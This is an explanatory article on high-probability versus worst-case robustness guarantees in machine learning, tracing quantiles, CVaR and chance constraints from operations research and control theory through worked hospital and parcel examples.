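# High-probability guarantees and worst-case robustness in machine learning, with a history of probabilistic relaxations

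## Average-case, worst-case and high-probability goals

In machine learning, a worst-case guarantee is a limit on a model's error that holds under every condition in a stated set, such as all slight changes to an image or all hospitals that might install a diagnostic system. A high-probability guarantee holds under all but a small share of the conditions, with each condition weighted by a probability distribution. Weakening a worst-case requirement in this way is called a probabilistic relaxation.

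Machine learning inherited the idea from older fields. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) traces it to control theory, to chance-constrained optimisation, which operations researchers developed from the late 1950s, and to smoothed analysis, which measures an algorithm's running time after small random changes to its input. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) lists later uses in fairness, reinforcement learning and robustness to altered inputs, and applies the idea to data from new sources.

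### Three objectives in one notation

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. It can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, or it can vary by degree, as the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome does. The risk of a model is its expected loss, which is the mean over all the examples the data source could produce, weighted by how often each occurs. Nobody can compute the risk exactly because the distribution of the data is unknown. Ordinary training therefore minimises the mean loss over a finite set of examples, a method called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

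Robustness becomes a concern when something besides the individual example can vary. Here z denotes such a condition, and Z denotes the set of all conditions considered. In research on perturbations, z is a small change to an input, such as noise on the pixels of a photograph, and Z contains every change up to a certain size. In research on domains, z is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital or a wildlife camera. In research on fairness, z can be a person. L(f, z) is the loss of model f under condition z. When z is a hospital, L(f, z) is itself a risk, the mean loss over that hospital's patients.

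The average-case objective needs a distribution Q over the conditions:

minimise over f: the expected value of L(f, z), where z follows Q.

The worst-case objective needs only the set Z:

minimise over f: the maximum of L(f, z) over all z in Z.

A different way of writing the maximum leads to the third objective. The largest of a collection of numbers is also the smallest number that none of them exceeds, so the worst-case objective is the same as:

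minimise over f and t: t, subject to L(f, z) ≤ t for all z in Z.

Nothing has changed so far, except that the words "for all" now stand in a constraint, where they can give way. Bring back the distribution Q and ask only that the bound t hold with probability at least α:

minimise over f and t: t, subject to Pr[L(f, z) ≤ t] ≥ α, where z follows Q.

For any fixed model, the smallest t that meets this constraint is the α-quantile of its loss, known in finance as the value at risk (VaR) at level α. The share of losses that may exceed t is the failure level, ε = 1 − α. A chance constraint is one that must hold with at least a given probability. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) arrives at the same objective by starting from a chance constraint and minimising its threshold.

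Setting α = 1 gives the essential supremum, the smallest bound that holds with probability one. Unlike the maximum, it ignores conditions of probability zero. Suppose a perturbation is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 and a model fails only at exactly 0.3. The maximum of its 0–1 loss is 1, but the essential supremum is 0. In practice the difference is often small, and Eastwood and colleagues regard the essential supremum as no less conservative than the maximum. The objective can ignore conditions with positive probability only when α is below 1. At α = 0.5 it is the median loss, which agrees with the average-case objective if the mean and median losses are equal for every model.

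These objectives specify how to combine performance across conditions, but they usually still average over something else. Robey and colleagues take a quantile over the perturbations of each image and then average over images. Eastwood and colleagues instead average over the examples within each domain and then take a quantile over domains. If the domains are hospitals, a model can therefore have low risk in 95% of them and still make serious errors on some patients in every one.

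### One hundred hospitals

Suppose a health service must choose among three diagnostic models for 100 hospitals and counts each hospital equally.

| Model | Loss in the hospitals | Mean | Maximum | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 99 hospitals, 50 in one | 1.49 | 50 | 1 |
| B | 4 in all 100 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0.5 in 90 hospitals, 9 in ten | 1.35 | 9 | 9 |

Each objective leads to a different purchase, because model C has the lowest mean, B the lowest maximum and A the lowest 95% quantile. C's 95% quantile is 9, because the bound must cover 95 hospitals and a bound of 0.5 covers only 90. For A, a bound of 1 covers 99.

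The best model depends on the level. At any level up to 90%, C has the lowest quantile, at 0.5. Above 90% and up to 99%, A is best. Above 99%, the calculation includes the single bad hospital, which raises A's quantile from 1 to 50 and makes B best. If a health service chose between 90% and 95% without careful thought, its choice between C and A would be largely arbitrary.

A's loss of 50 has no effect at all on its 95% quantile. If the loss in that hospital were 5,000, the mean would rise to 50.99 and the quantile would stay at 1. (Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the mean loss over the worst 1 − α share of conditions, does respond: over A's five worst hospitals it is 10.8.)

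Real data can show the same pattern. Eastwood and colleagues measured the risk of a model after ordinary training on a benchmark of molecular graphs with 43,793 test domains. The mean over domains was 0.051 and the 99% quantile was 0.49, but the maximum was 16.04. About 438 domains can lie above the 99% quantile, and the quantile is the same whether their risks are 0.5 or 16. The maximum may also be unreliable, because the domains hold 3.6 samples on average and it may come from a handful of molecules.

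### Confidence and level

"High probability" can refer to either level or confidence in this literature, and the two are easily confused. The level is the share of conditions in which a bound holds. For example, in 99% of hospitals, model A has a loss of at most 1. This is a fact about the model and the distribution Q, whether or not anyone has checked it. Confidence is the probability, over the random data used to infer such a fact, that the inference is correct.

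Suppose an inspector visits 20 of the 100 hospitals at random, finds that model C has a loss of 0.5 in every one, and concludes that C's loss is at most 0.5 in at least 95% of hospitals. This is false, since the true share is 90%. The inspector will make this mistake about 9.5% of the time, because that is how often a random sample of 20 hospitals misses all ten bad ones. More visits would make the mistake rarer but would not reduce C's loss in those ten hospitals.

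A complete guarantee gives both numbers: with 99% confidence over the random choice of hospitals inspected, the model's loss is at most 1 in at least 95% of the hospitals that will use it. In symbols, with S for the random sample and 1 − β for the confidence:

Pr over S { Pr over z [L(f, z) ≤ t] ≥ 1 − ε } ≥ 1 − β.

The model f may depend on S, as it does when S is the training data. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (2026), which is about inferring a decision-maker's goals from past decisions, contains a theorem of this form. Given enough training cases, the probability is at least 1 − β that the sample yields a rule that matches the decision-maker's choice in a new case with probability at least 1 − ε.

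The word "quantile" can have either of the two meanings. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) takes a quantile over the random outcomes of a learning algorithm's interaction with its environment, then takes the largest such quantile over every environment in a class. This objective sets aside unlucky runs but is still worst-case over environments.

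The best-known confidence statement in the field belongs to probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A class of models is PAC learnable if, for every data distribution, every tolerance η > 0 and every β > 0, a finite number of examples lets some learning rule return, with probability at least 1 − β, a model whose risk is within η of the lowest in the class. The number of examples may depend on η and β but not on the distribution. "Probably" refers to β and "approximately" to η. (Most textbooks write ε for this tolerance, which invites confusion with the failure level.)

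If the loss is 0 or 1, the risk is an error rate, and a PAC bound then contains its own probability level, which applies to new examples from the training distribution. An error rate of 2%, for instance, means correct answers on 98% of such examples. This level does not cover perturbations of those examples or data from other hospitals.

An ordinary PAC bound therefore provides no worst-case robustness, for two reasons, the simpler of which is arithmetic. By Markov's inequality, if a loss is never negative and has mean m, at most a fraction m/t of conditions can have a loss of t or more. Model A's mean of 1.49 thus implies that no more than about 3% of hospitals have a loss of 50 or more. But the same mean would allow a loss of 149 in one hospital if the other 99 had none, and a loss of 1,490 if there were a thousand hospitals. When t equals the mean, the limit is 100%, so it rules nothing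 out. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) object on these grounds to training constraints on average loss, because such constraints control neither how often individual points violate a requirement nor by how much.

The other reason is that perturbed inputs may have no weight in the average. If the data consist of only two inputs, 0 and 1, a model that is right on both but wrong at 0.01 has zero risk, yet it errs when the input 0 is perturbed by 0.01. Image classifiers behave similarly. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, Robey and colleagues trained a network with ordinary ERM and found it correct on 94.38% of unaltered test images. When an attack algorithm changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, accuracy fell to 1.25%.

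Better learning rules cannot close this gap in general. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) shows that no robust counterpart of PAC learning can work for every distribution under a strict definition of robustness, in which a model errs if its prediction differs from the true label anywhere in a small neighbourhood of the input. The thesis also shows that a low ordinary risk does limit the robust risk for certain simple classes of models when the perturbations are small enough, but this result relies on the distribution not varying too sharply between neighbouring inputs.

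### Reasons for relaxing, and what they assume

Most arguments for relaxation begin with the performance that caution sacrifices. Compared with A, model B has 3 more units of loss in each of 99 hospitals and 46 fewer in one. Eastwood and colleagues argue that training for the worst domain tends to produce overly conservative models, because the outcomes it guards against are unlikely in practice. Robey and colleagues argue similarly that a few rare perturbations account for most of the damage that worst-case training does to ordinary performance. They point mainly to adversarial training, which trains on the most damaging perturbation found for each example and usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. The argument is strong when it makes sense to add up losses. But if a loss of 50 means that a hospital misses most of its cancers, then 297 units of minor inconvenience elsewhere are not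 obviously the larger harm, and B may be the better choice.

Computation is another reason to relax the worst-case goal. For a neural network, finding the worst perturbation is a non-concave optimisation problem, so attack algorithms search for bad perturbations with no guarantee of finding the worst one. Estimating the share of perturbations that cause failure is easier, since one can draw perturbations at random and count the failures. This advantage shrinks as failures become rare, because a failure with probability one in a million takes about a million random draws, on average, to appear. A quantile is also hard to train on. Robey and colleagues describe theirs as non-convex and non-smooth, and their algorithm minimises CVaR instead.

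Other problems have no worst-case solution. Eastwood and colleagues point out that training data come from a finite number of domains, so no method can minimise the largest risk over all domains unless something restricts how the unseen ones may differ. An unseen hospital, for example, might in principle label every scan the opposite way. With perturbations, the obstacle is the number of examples needed. Robey and colleagues prove that, for any small tolerance, there is a class of models for which the relaxed problem needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, while the worst-case problem needs a number that grows without limit as the tolerance shrinks.

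That theorem establishes that such classes exist, but relaxing does not always make every class learnable, and how much it helps depends on the exact form of the relaxation. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) considers learners that must return a model from the class they started with. In ordinary PAC learning of yes-or-no labels, such a learner succeeds whenever the class has a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to the number of points the class can label in every possible way. The paper shows that a finite VC dimension is no longer enough under one natural relaxation of worst-case robustness.

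The difference between "almost all" and "all" also affects what can be guaranteed from a sample. Boero and colleagues study constraints that must hold with probability one over the data, and find that the standard conditions for PAC learning are not enough to guarantee a rate of learning under such constraints. Chance constraints are easier to handle because they permit a share of violations, so a theorist can reason from the number of violations in a sample. Even for the stricter problem, Boero and colleagues define successful learning as requiring the constraint to hold only with probability at least 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − β, after finitely many examples.

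All three reasons assume a distribution Q that describes the conditions of use, and the result can depend on Q. In the hospital example, every hospital counted equally. Suppose instead that the health service weights hospitals by their number of patients, and that the one hospital where A fails treats 10% of all patients. A's 95% quantile is then 50, C's is still 9, and B becomes the best choice at the 95% level, even though the models have not changed.

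Eastwood and colleagues describe how one might justify a particular Q. In their procedure, one chooses 100 US hospitals at random, collects and labels their data, trains at the desired α, and deploys the system in all US hospitals, where it should succeed with probability about α. This requires the training and deployment hospitals to be independent draws from one distribution. They admit that this is rarely true, since hospitals share funders and suppliers, and that hospitals that open later are a weak point.

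The appropriate robustness goal depends on whether someone is choosing the perturbations. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, considers worst-case robustness the relevant goal for security, where an attacker looks for the most damaging input. For a system in benign surroundings, where noise comes from a sensor or the weather, Zhao thinks it is enough to keep the probability of failure below an acceptable threshold. The distinction is sensible, but estimating that probability requires a distribution of perturbations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, observe that research on probabilistic robustness has always assumed a fixed and known distribution, usually Gaussian or uniform, and that practitioners seldom know the true one. Choosing the wrong distribution can understate the risk of failure.

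One response is to name a set of plausible distributions and guard against the least favourable among them. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* does this for value at risk, taking its largest value over such a set. Wang and colleagues do the same for the probability that a classifier keeps its correct prediction under perturbation. They prove that their measure is at most the probability under any single distribution in the set, and at least the worst-case measure of adversarial robustness. How far the guarantee is relaxed depends on the size of the set. If the set contains every distribution over the allowed perturbations, including those that put all their weight on a single perturbation, their measure equals the worst-case measure.

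## Chance constraints and tail averages in operations research, from 1958

The chance constraint grew out of a scheduling problem at Standard Oil of New Jersey. The company made heating oil at several refineries, stored it and distributed it, while demand varied with the weather. In *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) set out to schedule production to meet this demand with limited storage and a required minimum stock.

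They first modeled the worst case. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that the team treated the problem as a game against nature and looked for the schedule that did best against the most damaging weather. They came to doubt this approach because it credited the weather with "clairvoyant malevolence". There was also the practical difficulty that the company's policy was to supply all demand, but some winters could produce more than it could meet. This had already happened several times, and only extraordinary measures outside the company's control had relieved the shortage.

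As a requirement on every possible winter, then, the policy had no solution. The team rewrote it as a rule that must hold with a stated probability:

Pr[supply ≥ demand] ≥ α.

Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, turned this into a general method for planning over time. They sought a decision rule, a function that sets each period's production from the demand observed so far. The simplest rule is a fixed plan that ignores new observations. For a fixed plan and a single uncertain demand, the chance constraint is easy to handle because it holds exactly when supply is at least the α-quantile of demand. A trained machine-learning model is usually a fixed plan, since its developers set its parameters before they know the conditions of use.

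### Several requirements at once

Most plans have to meet more than one requirement. Suppose an oil company supplies 100 towns and uses individual chance constraints to give each a 99% chance of receiving enough. If demand is independent across towns, the probability that all 100 receive enough is only 0.99^100, or about 37%. A joint chance constraint instead sets a minimum probability that all the requirements are met at once.

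Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, studied when ordinary optimisation methods can solve such a problem. The important property is convexity: a set of acceptable plans is convex if every mixture of two plans in it is also acceptable. When both the set and the cost are convex, an algorithm that keeps making small improvements cannot get stuck at a plan that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

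If the demands are independent, the joint probability is a product, F₁(y₁) × F₂(y₂) × …, where yᵢ is the supply to town i and Fᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that this supply is enough. A product of this kind is often not concave, but its logarithm is a sum:

log F₁(y₁) + log F₂(y₂) + … ≥ log α.

If each term of the sum is concave, the set of acceptable supplies is convex. *On Chance Constrained Programming Problems with Joint Constraints* (1973) gave a simple condition for this and showed that most probability distributions of practical importance satisfy it.

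Demand for heating oil is not independent across towns, however, since a cold front covers many of them at once. Prékopa, in *Logarithmic concave measures with application to stochastic programming* (1971), extended the result to a wide class of dependent variables, including normal variables with any pattern of correlation. His central inequality concerns two convex regions A and B and a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1:

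P(λA + (1 − λ)B) ≥ P(A)^λ × P(B)^(1 − λ).

Suppose one supply plan covers a set of demands A and another covers a set B. A mixture of the two plans, with weights λ and 1 − λ, covers the same mixture of A and B. If each plan succeeds with probability at least α, the mixture therefore succeeds with probability at least α^λ × α^(1 − λ) = α, so the acceptable plans form a convex set.

### The normal case

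In those examples the demands were random. Often the coefficients are random instead, as when a planner decides how many units xⱼ of each product to load and the weight aⱼ of a unit is uncertain. The chance constraint is then

Pr[a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b] ≥ α,

where b is the weight limit. Suppose the unit weights have a joint normal distribution. Any weighted sum of them is also normal, so the total has some mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives a standard normal variable, whose distribution function is Φ. The constraint becomes

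Φ((b − m(x)) / s(x)) ≥ α.

Write z_α for the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is 1.64 at the 95% level and 2.33 at the 99% level. The last inequality holds exactly when (b − m(x)) / s(x) ≥ z_α, or

m(x) + z_α · s(x) ≤ b.

This expression contains no probability and is an ordinary constraint on the mean load plus a safety margin. The standard deviation is a convex function of x, because mixing two loads never gives a standard deviation above the same mixture of their standard deviations. The acceptable loads therefore form a convex set whenever z_α is not negative, that is, at any level of 50% or more. Standard software can then solve the problem quickly as a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem with square-root terms like this one.

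This convenience is unusual. In *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) point out that an efficient method needs both a convex set and a fast way to compute the probability. For a single linear constraint with random coefficients, they knew both to hold only when the coefficients' distribution is a linear transformation, possibly with a shift, of one that looks the same in every direction. The normal distribution is the simplest example.

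### Why most chance constraints are hard

A small example from the survey *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2021) shows how convexity fails. Two requirements must both be met with probability at least 60% across nine scenarios, which can be read as joint demands for two products. A supply of 0.75 of the first product and 1.25 of the second covers both demands with probability 0.66, and a supply of 0.5 and 1.5 covers them with probability 0.70. The midpoint, 0.625 and 1.375, covers them with probability only 0.46, because it has too little of the first product for one common scenario and too little of the second for another.

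Even checking a single plan can be hard. Nemirovski and Shapiro cite a result by Leonid Khachiyan about linear constraints whose coefficients are independent and uniform, one of the simplest non-normal cases. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can compute the probability of satisfying such a constraint in time polynomial in the number of coefficients and the number of digits of accuracy. Simulation works when a rough estimate is enough and failures are not too rare.

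Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe how current solvers can handle a distribution that is a finite list of scenarios, such as a record of past winters. They give each scenario a binary variable that is 0 if the plan must cover the scenario and 1 if it may ignore it. With N equally likely scenarios, at most εN of these variables can be 1. If the original requirements are linear, the result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers accept such programs directly.

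The hard part is deciding which scenarios to ignore. With one requirement and random demand, the planner ignores those with the largest demands. With two or more requirements, the largest demands for different products can fall in different scenarios, and the survey cites a proof that the problem is then NP-hard. Solvers begin by letting the switches take fractional values, which gives a poor estimate of the true cost. Researchers have improved the estimate by adding constraints that every valid plan must satisfy. For instance, if a plan may ignore ten scenarios, its supply of each product must be at least the eleventh-largest demand for that product. These constraints have made large instances solvable, although the survey still ranks chance-constrained problems among the hardest in optimisation.

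### One hundred parcels

How much a chance constraint loosens the worst-case requirement depends on how the uncertain quantities vary together. Suppose a van carries 100 parcels, each with a weight uniformly distributed between 7 and 13 kg. In the worst case, every parcel weighs 13 kg and the load is 1,300 kg.

The mean weight of a parcel is 10 kg, so the mean total for 100 parcels is 1,000 kg. The variance of each weight is 6²/12 = 3. If the weights are independent, their variances add, so the total has a variance of 300 and a standard deviation of 17.3 kg. A sum of 100 such weights is very close to normal, so the 99% quantile of the load is about 1,000 + 2.33 × 17.3, or 1,040 kg. The planner saves 260 kg of capacity by accepting one overloaded van in a hundred.

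Now suppose the parcels all have the same random weight, perhaps because they all contain the same product from the same batch. The load is then 100 times a single uniform weight. Its 99% quantile is 100 × 12.94 = 1,294 kg, and the saving shrinks to 6 kg. A van built for 1,040 kg would be overloaded 43% of the time.

Nearly all of the saving therefore comes from independence, because light parcels then tend to offset heavy ones. The failure level of 1% contributes very little by itself. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between every pair of parcels raises the standard deviation of the load from 17.3 to 57 kg. If the total is still roughly normal, the 99% load rises to about 1,133 kg, which more than triples the safety margin. Yet a planner who weighed 100 pairs of parcels could not reliably tell a correlation of 0.1 from zero, because the standard error of the estimate would also be about 0.1.

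### Worst-case optimisation with a smaller set

Other researchers used sets instead of probabilities. In robust optimisation, a plan must satisfy its constraints for every value of the uncertain quantities in a chosen uncertainty set. Allen Soyster's 1973 linear model lets every coefficient take its worst value at once, which gives 1,300 kg for the parcels. In the late 1990s, Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski developed versions with ellipsoidal sets, which leave out the corners where many coefficients are extreme together.

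With an ellipsoidal set, the safety margin is a number Ω times the square root of the sum of the squared maximum deviations. This resembles the normal case, but the probability guarantee needs much less information. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that if the deviations are independent, have mean zero and stay within known limits, the probability of violating the constraint is at most exp(−Ω²/2). A failure level of 1% requires Ω = 3.03. Each of the 100 parcels can deviate by up to 3 kg, so the margin is 3.03 × √(100 × 3²) = 91 kg and the planned load is 1,091 kg. This is 51 kg more than the earlier figure because the guarantee does not assume that the weights are uniformly distributed.

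An ellipsoid turns a linear problem into a quadratic one. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a set that keeps the problem linear. The planner chooses a budget of uncertainty, Γ, and protects against every case in which at most Γ coefficients take their worst values while the rest stay at their expected values. For the parcels, the planned load is 1,000 + 3Γ. A budget of 0 gives the average load, and a budget of 100 gives Soyster's worst case.

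Bertsimas and Sim also proved that the plan usually works when more than Γ coefficients deviate. If the n deviations are independent and symmetric about zero, the probability of a violation is at most

exp(−Γ² / 2n).

For 100 parcels and a failure level of 1%, this requires a budget of 30.3 and again gives 1,091 kg. A sharper bound in the same paper, approximately 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n), lowers the budget to 24.3 and the load to 1,073 kg. The required budget grows roughly with the square root of n, so the share of coefficients that need protection falls as the problem gets larger.

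A budgeted plan has two guarantees. It is certain to work if at most Γ parcels are overweight, whatever the probabilities are. It also works with probability 99%, but only if the weights are independent. If the weights vary together, a van built for 1,073 kg is overloaded 38% of the time. Anyone who quotes the 99% without this condition is assuming independence, as the planner who chose 1,040 kg did.

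### Averaging over the tail

Value at risk does not reflect the size of the losses beyond it, and it can also penalise diversification. Suppose each of two independent loans has a 4% chance of losing 100. An investor who puts everything into one loan has a 95% value at risk of 0, because the chance of any loss is below 5%. If the investor splits the money equally, the chance that at least one loan defaults is 7.84%, and the value at risk rises to 50. Value at risk is therefore not convex, because a mixture of two portfolios can have a higher value at risk than either portfolio alone.

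R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 how to compute conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst 1 − α share of losses, without first finding the quantile:

CVaR at level α = minimum over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊] / (1 − α) }.

Here L is the loss, E is the expected value, and (L − t)₊ is the amount by which L exceeds t, or zero if it does not.

This works because raising t by a small amount has two effects. The first term rises by the same amount, and the second falls by that amount times Pr[L > t] / (1 − α), since only losses above t contribute to it. The effects balance when Pr[L > t] = 1 − α, which is when t is the α-quantile. At that point the expression equals the quantile plus the average excess over it in the tail, which is the tail mean. CVaR is therefore never below value at risk. When several cases have the same loss, as in the hospital example, the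 formula includes just enough of them to make up the required share.

In the hospital example, model A's 95% quantile is 1 and one hospital in a hundred exceeds it by 49, so the formula gives a CVaR of 1 + (0.01 × 49)/0.05 = 10.8. Model B has a loss of 4 everywhere, so its CVaR is 4. Model C has a loss of 9 in ten hospitals, which fill the worst 5%, so its CVaR is 9. Model B therefore has the lowest CVaR, although model A has the lowest 95% quantile.

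CVaR also differs from the quantile in changing continuously with the level. C's quantile jumps from 0.5 to 9 as the level passes 90%. By CVaR, C is the best model below a level of 28%, A is best from there to about 84%, and B is best above that. The two competing models have equal CVaR at each changeover, so a health service that sets the level slightly too high or too low loses little as measured by CVaR. A service that uses quantiles could lose much more from a similar error near 90%.

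CVaR is convex as well. In the loan example it is 80 for a single loan and 51.6 for the equal split, so diversification lowers it. If the loss is a convex function of the plan in every scenario, the expression inside Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimum is convex in the plan and t together, so a planner can minimise over both at once. With linear losses and a finite list of scenarios, the problem is a linear program without switches. Bertsimas and Sim's budget stays linear for a closely related reason. When Γ is a whole number, its safety margin is the sum of the Γ largest possible deviations, which equals the minimum over t of Γt plus the total amount by which deviations exceed t.

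(A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so CVaR does not make training convex. It does give the training algorithm a usable slope, because the size of every loss above t matters. With a quantile, small changes to those losses usually have no effect.)

### How tight is CVaR?

CVaR is never below value at risk, so a plan whose CVaR meets a limit also satisfies the corresponding chance constraint. But a plan can satisfy the chance constraint and still exceed the limit on CVaR. Model A, for example, has a loss of at most 4 in 99% of hospitals, but its 95% CVaR is above 4. Limiting CVaR is therefore a conservative approximation of the chance constraint, which excludes some acceptable plans but makes the problem convex.

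Researchers often describe CVaR as the tightest convex approximation of a chance constraint. Nemirovski and Shapiro proved something narrower. They consider a single constraint F ≤ 0 that may fail with probability at most ε, and they bound the failure probability with a generating function ψ. This function must be non-negative, non-decreasing and convex, with ψ(0) = 1 and ψ(u) > 1 for every u > 0. Since ψ is at least 1 wherever the constraint fails and never negative elsewhere,

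Pr[F > 0] ≤ E[ψ(F/t)] for every t > 0.

The chance constraint holds if some t makes the right-hand side at most ε. Each ψ gives a different approximation, and a smaller ψ gives a tighter one.

Convexity determines the smallest choice of ψ. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so ψ(u) is at least 1 + au, where a is the slope just to the right of zero. It is also at least 0. The smallest possible function for that slope is therefore the larger of 1 + au and 0. Changing a has the same effect as changing t, which the planner is free to choose, so a can be set to 1. Substituting the larger of 1 + u and 0 into the bound and rearranging gives the condition that the CVaR of F at level 1 − ε is at most zero.

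So CVaR is the tightest approximation among those that come from a generating function of this kind, but not among all convex approximations. In the normal case, for example, the exact constraint is already convex, and its multiplier at the 99% level is 2.33, compared with 2.67 for CVaR. For the independent parcels the difference is small, with a CVaR of 1,046 kg and a quantile of 1,040 kg. With heavier tails the gap can be much larger, as the hospital example shows.

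CVaR gives the tightest bound, but Nemirovski and Shapiro note that it is unclear how to compute it efficiently, even for a sum of independent variables with simple, known distributions. They therefore also study the exponential function, ψ(u) = eᵘ. The expected value of the exponential of a sum of independent variables is easy to compute because it is a product with one factor for each variable. They call the resulting bound the Bernstein approximation. It gives about 1,052 kg for the parcels, only 6 kg more than CVaR.

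### When the distribution is unknown

Not knowing the distribution matters most in the tail. A record of 100 past loads contains about one load above the 99% quantile, so an estimate of that quantile depends heavily on one or two observations. CVaR is no easier to estimate, because it also depends on the size of losses that the record may not contain.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the single distribution with a set of plausible ones, called an ambiguity set, and minimises the largest expected loss over the set. The idea is as old as the chance constraint. In 1958 Herbert Scarf solved an inventory problem in which the planner knew only the mean and variance of demand. A distributionally robust chance constraint applies the same principle to a probability:

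Pr_P[L ≤ t] ≥ 1 − ε for every distribution P in the ambiguity set.

Küçükyavuz and Jiang review two main kinds of set. A moment set contains every distribution with certain known features, typically the mean and variance. For a single linear constraint the robust version has a simple form, which follows from a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality:

mean + √((1 − ε)/ε) × standard deviation ≤ limit.

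This is the normal formula with a different multiplier, so it is convex too. The problem is therefore easier to solve than it is for most specific distributions, even though less is known about the distribution. However, the margin is bigger. At a failure level of 1%, the multiplier is 9.95 instead of 2.33, which raises the planned load for the parcels to 1,172 kg. The least favourable distribution is also implausible for parcels, because it gives a load of 1,172 kg with probability 1% and 998 kg the rest of the time.

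The other kind is a Wasserstein set, which contains every distribution close to the one in the records. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Suppose the planner allows a distance of 1 kg. An adversary could then add 100 kg to each of the heaviest 1% of recorded loads and leave the rest unchanged. If no recorded load exceeds the limit, the robust chance constraint therefore requires the average of the heaviest 1%, which is the CVaR, to be at least 100 kg below the limit. For records that resemble the independent parcels, this means planning for about 1,146 kg.

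The example shows how sensitive the method is to the chosen distance. At a failure level of 1%, each additional kilogram of allowed distance adds 100 kg to the margin, and at 0.1% it would add 1,000 kg. If some recorded loads exceed the limit, they count as zero distance from it, so the problem is no longer convex and again needs the binary variables of mixed-integer programming.

For the parcels, the most important unknown is how the weights vary together. Suppose the planner is sure that each weight is uniform between 7 and 13 kg but knows nothing about this dependence. The 99% quantile of a van's total load can then be higher than it would be if all the weights rose and fell together. For example, suppose that in a little over 1% of vans every parcel weighs between about 12.94 and 13 kg, and that the parcels are paired so that one is at the top of this range when its partner is at the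 bottom. Each of these vans then carries almost 1,297 kg, and the 99% quantile is just under that figure.

| What the planner knows or assumes | Planned load at the 99% level |
|---|---|
| Weights uniform and independent | 1,040 kg |
| Weights independent, symmetric about 10 kg, within 7–13 kg | 1,073 kg |
| Weights independent, mean 10 kg, within 7–13 kg | 1,091 kg |
| Only the mean (1,000 kg) and standard deviation (17.3 kg) of the total | 1,172 kg |
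| Weights uniform, all moving together | 1,294 kg |
| Weights uniform, dependence unknown | just under 1,297 kg |
| Only the range 7–13 kg | 1,300 kg |

The fourth row is less cautious than it appears, because the standard deviation of 17.3 kg was calculated by assuming that parcel weights are independent. A planner could justify that figure directly from measurements of the total load of many vans, but not from the weights of individual parcels alone.

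### CVaR as a worst case

CVaR has a second definition, which makes it a form of DRO. Start with the original distribution Q and let an adversary change the weights of the conditions, subject to the rule that no condition may receive more than 1/(1 − α) times its original weight. The largest expected loss that the adversary can achieve is exactly the CVaR at level α:

CVaR at level α = maximum of E_P[L] over all P with P(z) ≤ Q(z)/(1 − α) for every condition z.

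(For continuous distributions, the same limit applies to the probability density.) The adversary does best by giving the largest losses as much weight as the rule allows until the weights add up to one. This puts all the weight on the worst 1 − α share of conditions, so the expected loss is the mean loss over that share.

In the hospital example, each hospital starts with a weight of 1%. At the 95% level, the cap is twenty times that weight, so an adversary can give the hospital where model A fails a weight of 20%. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 1 = 10.8, as before. At level 0, the cap equals the original weight, so the adversary cannot change anything and CVaR is the ordinary mean. As the level approaches 100%, the cap stops limiting the adversary and CVaR approaches the worst case.

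This gives CVaR a meaning that value at risk lacks. A's CVaR of 10.8 is an upper bound on its average loss under every reweighting in which no hospital counts for more than 20%, including ones the health service did not foresee. For example, if the service later weights hospitals by patients, so that the one where A fails counts for 10%, A's average loss becomes 5.9. The 95% quantile gives no such bound, and the same reweighting raises it from 1 to 50.

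But the adversary can only reweight conditions that Q already includes. A hospital with zero weight in Q still has zero weight after multiplication by twenty, so CVaR does not protect against a type of hospital that the service never considered. A Wasserstein set can include such a hospital because it allows probability to move to new values, but someone must then decide how far a new hospital could plausibly be from the known ones.

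## Random sampling and the scenario approach in control theory, from the 1990s

Control engineers came to probabilistic guarantees from worst-case methods, on which robust control had mainly relied since the early 1980s. Calafiore and Dabbene (2006), in *Probabilistic and Randomized Methods for Design under Uncertainty*, contrast this with optimisation, which started with probabilities in the 1950s and took up worst-case methods much later.

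A controller is a rule that sets an input, such as the power of a heater, from measurements of a system, which engineers call the plant. Take a plant with a single state x, the gap between the actual and the desired temperature, which changes at the rate

dx/dt = p·x + q·u.

Here u is the controller's input, q is how strongly that input affects the gap, and p is the rate at which the gap would grow without control (or shrink, if p is negative). The simplest controller sets u = −K·x for a fixed gain K. The rate of change is then (p − Kq)·x, so the gap dies out when p < Kq. A system in which such gaps die out is called stable.

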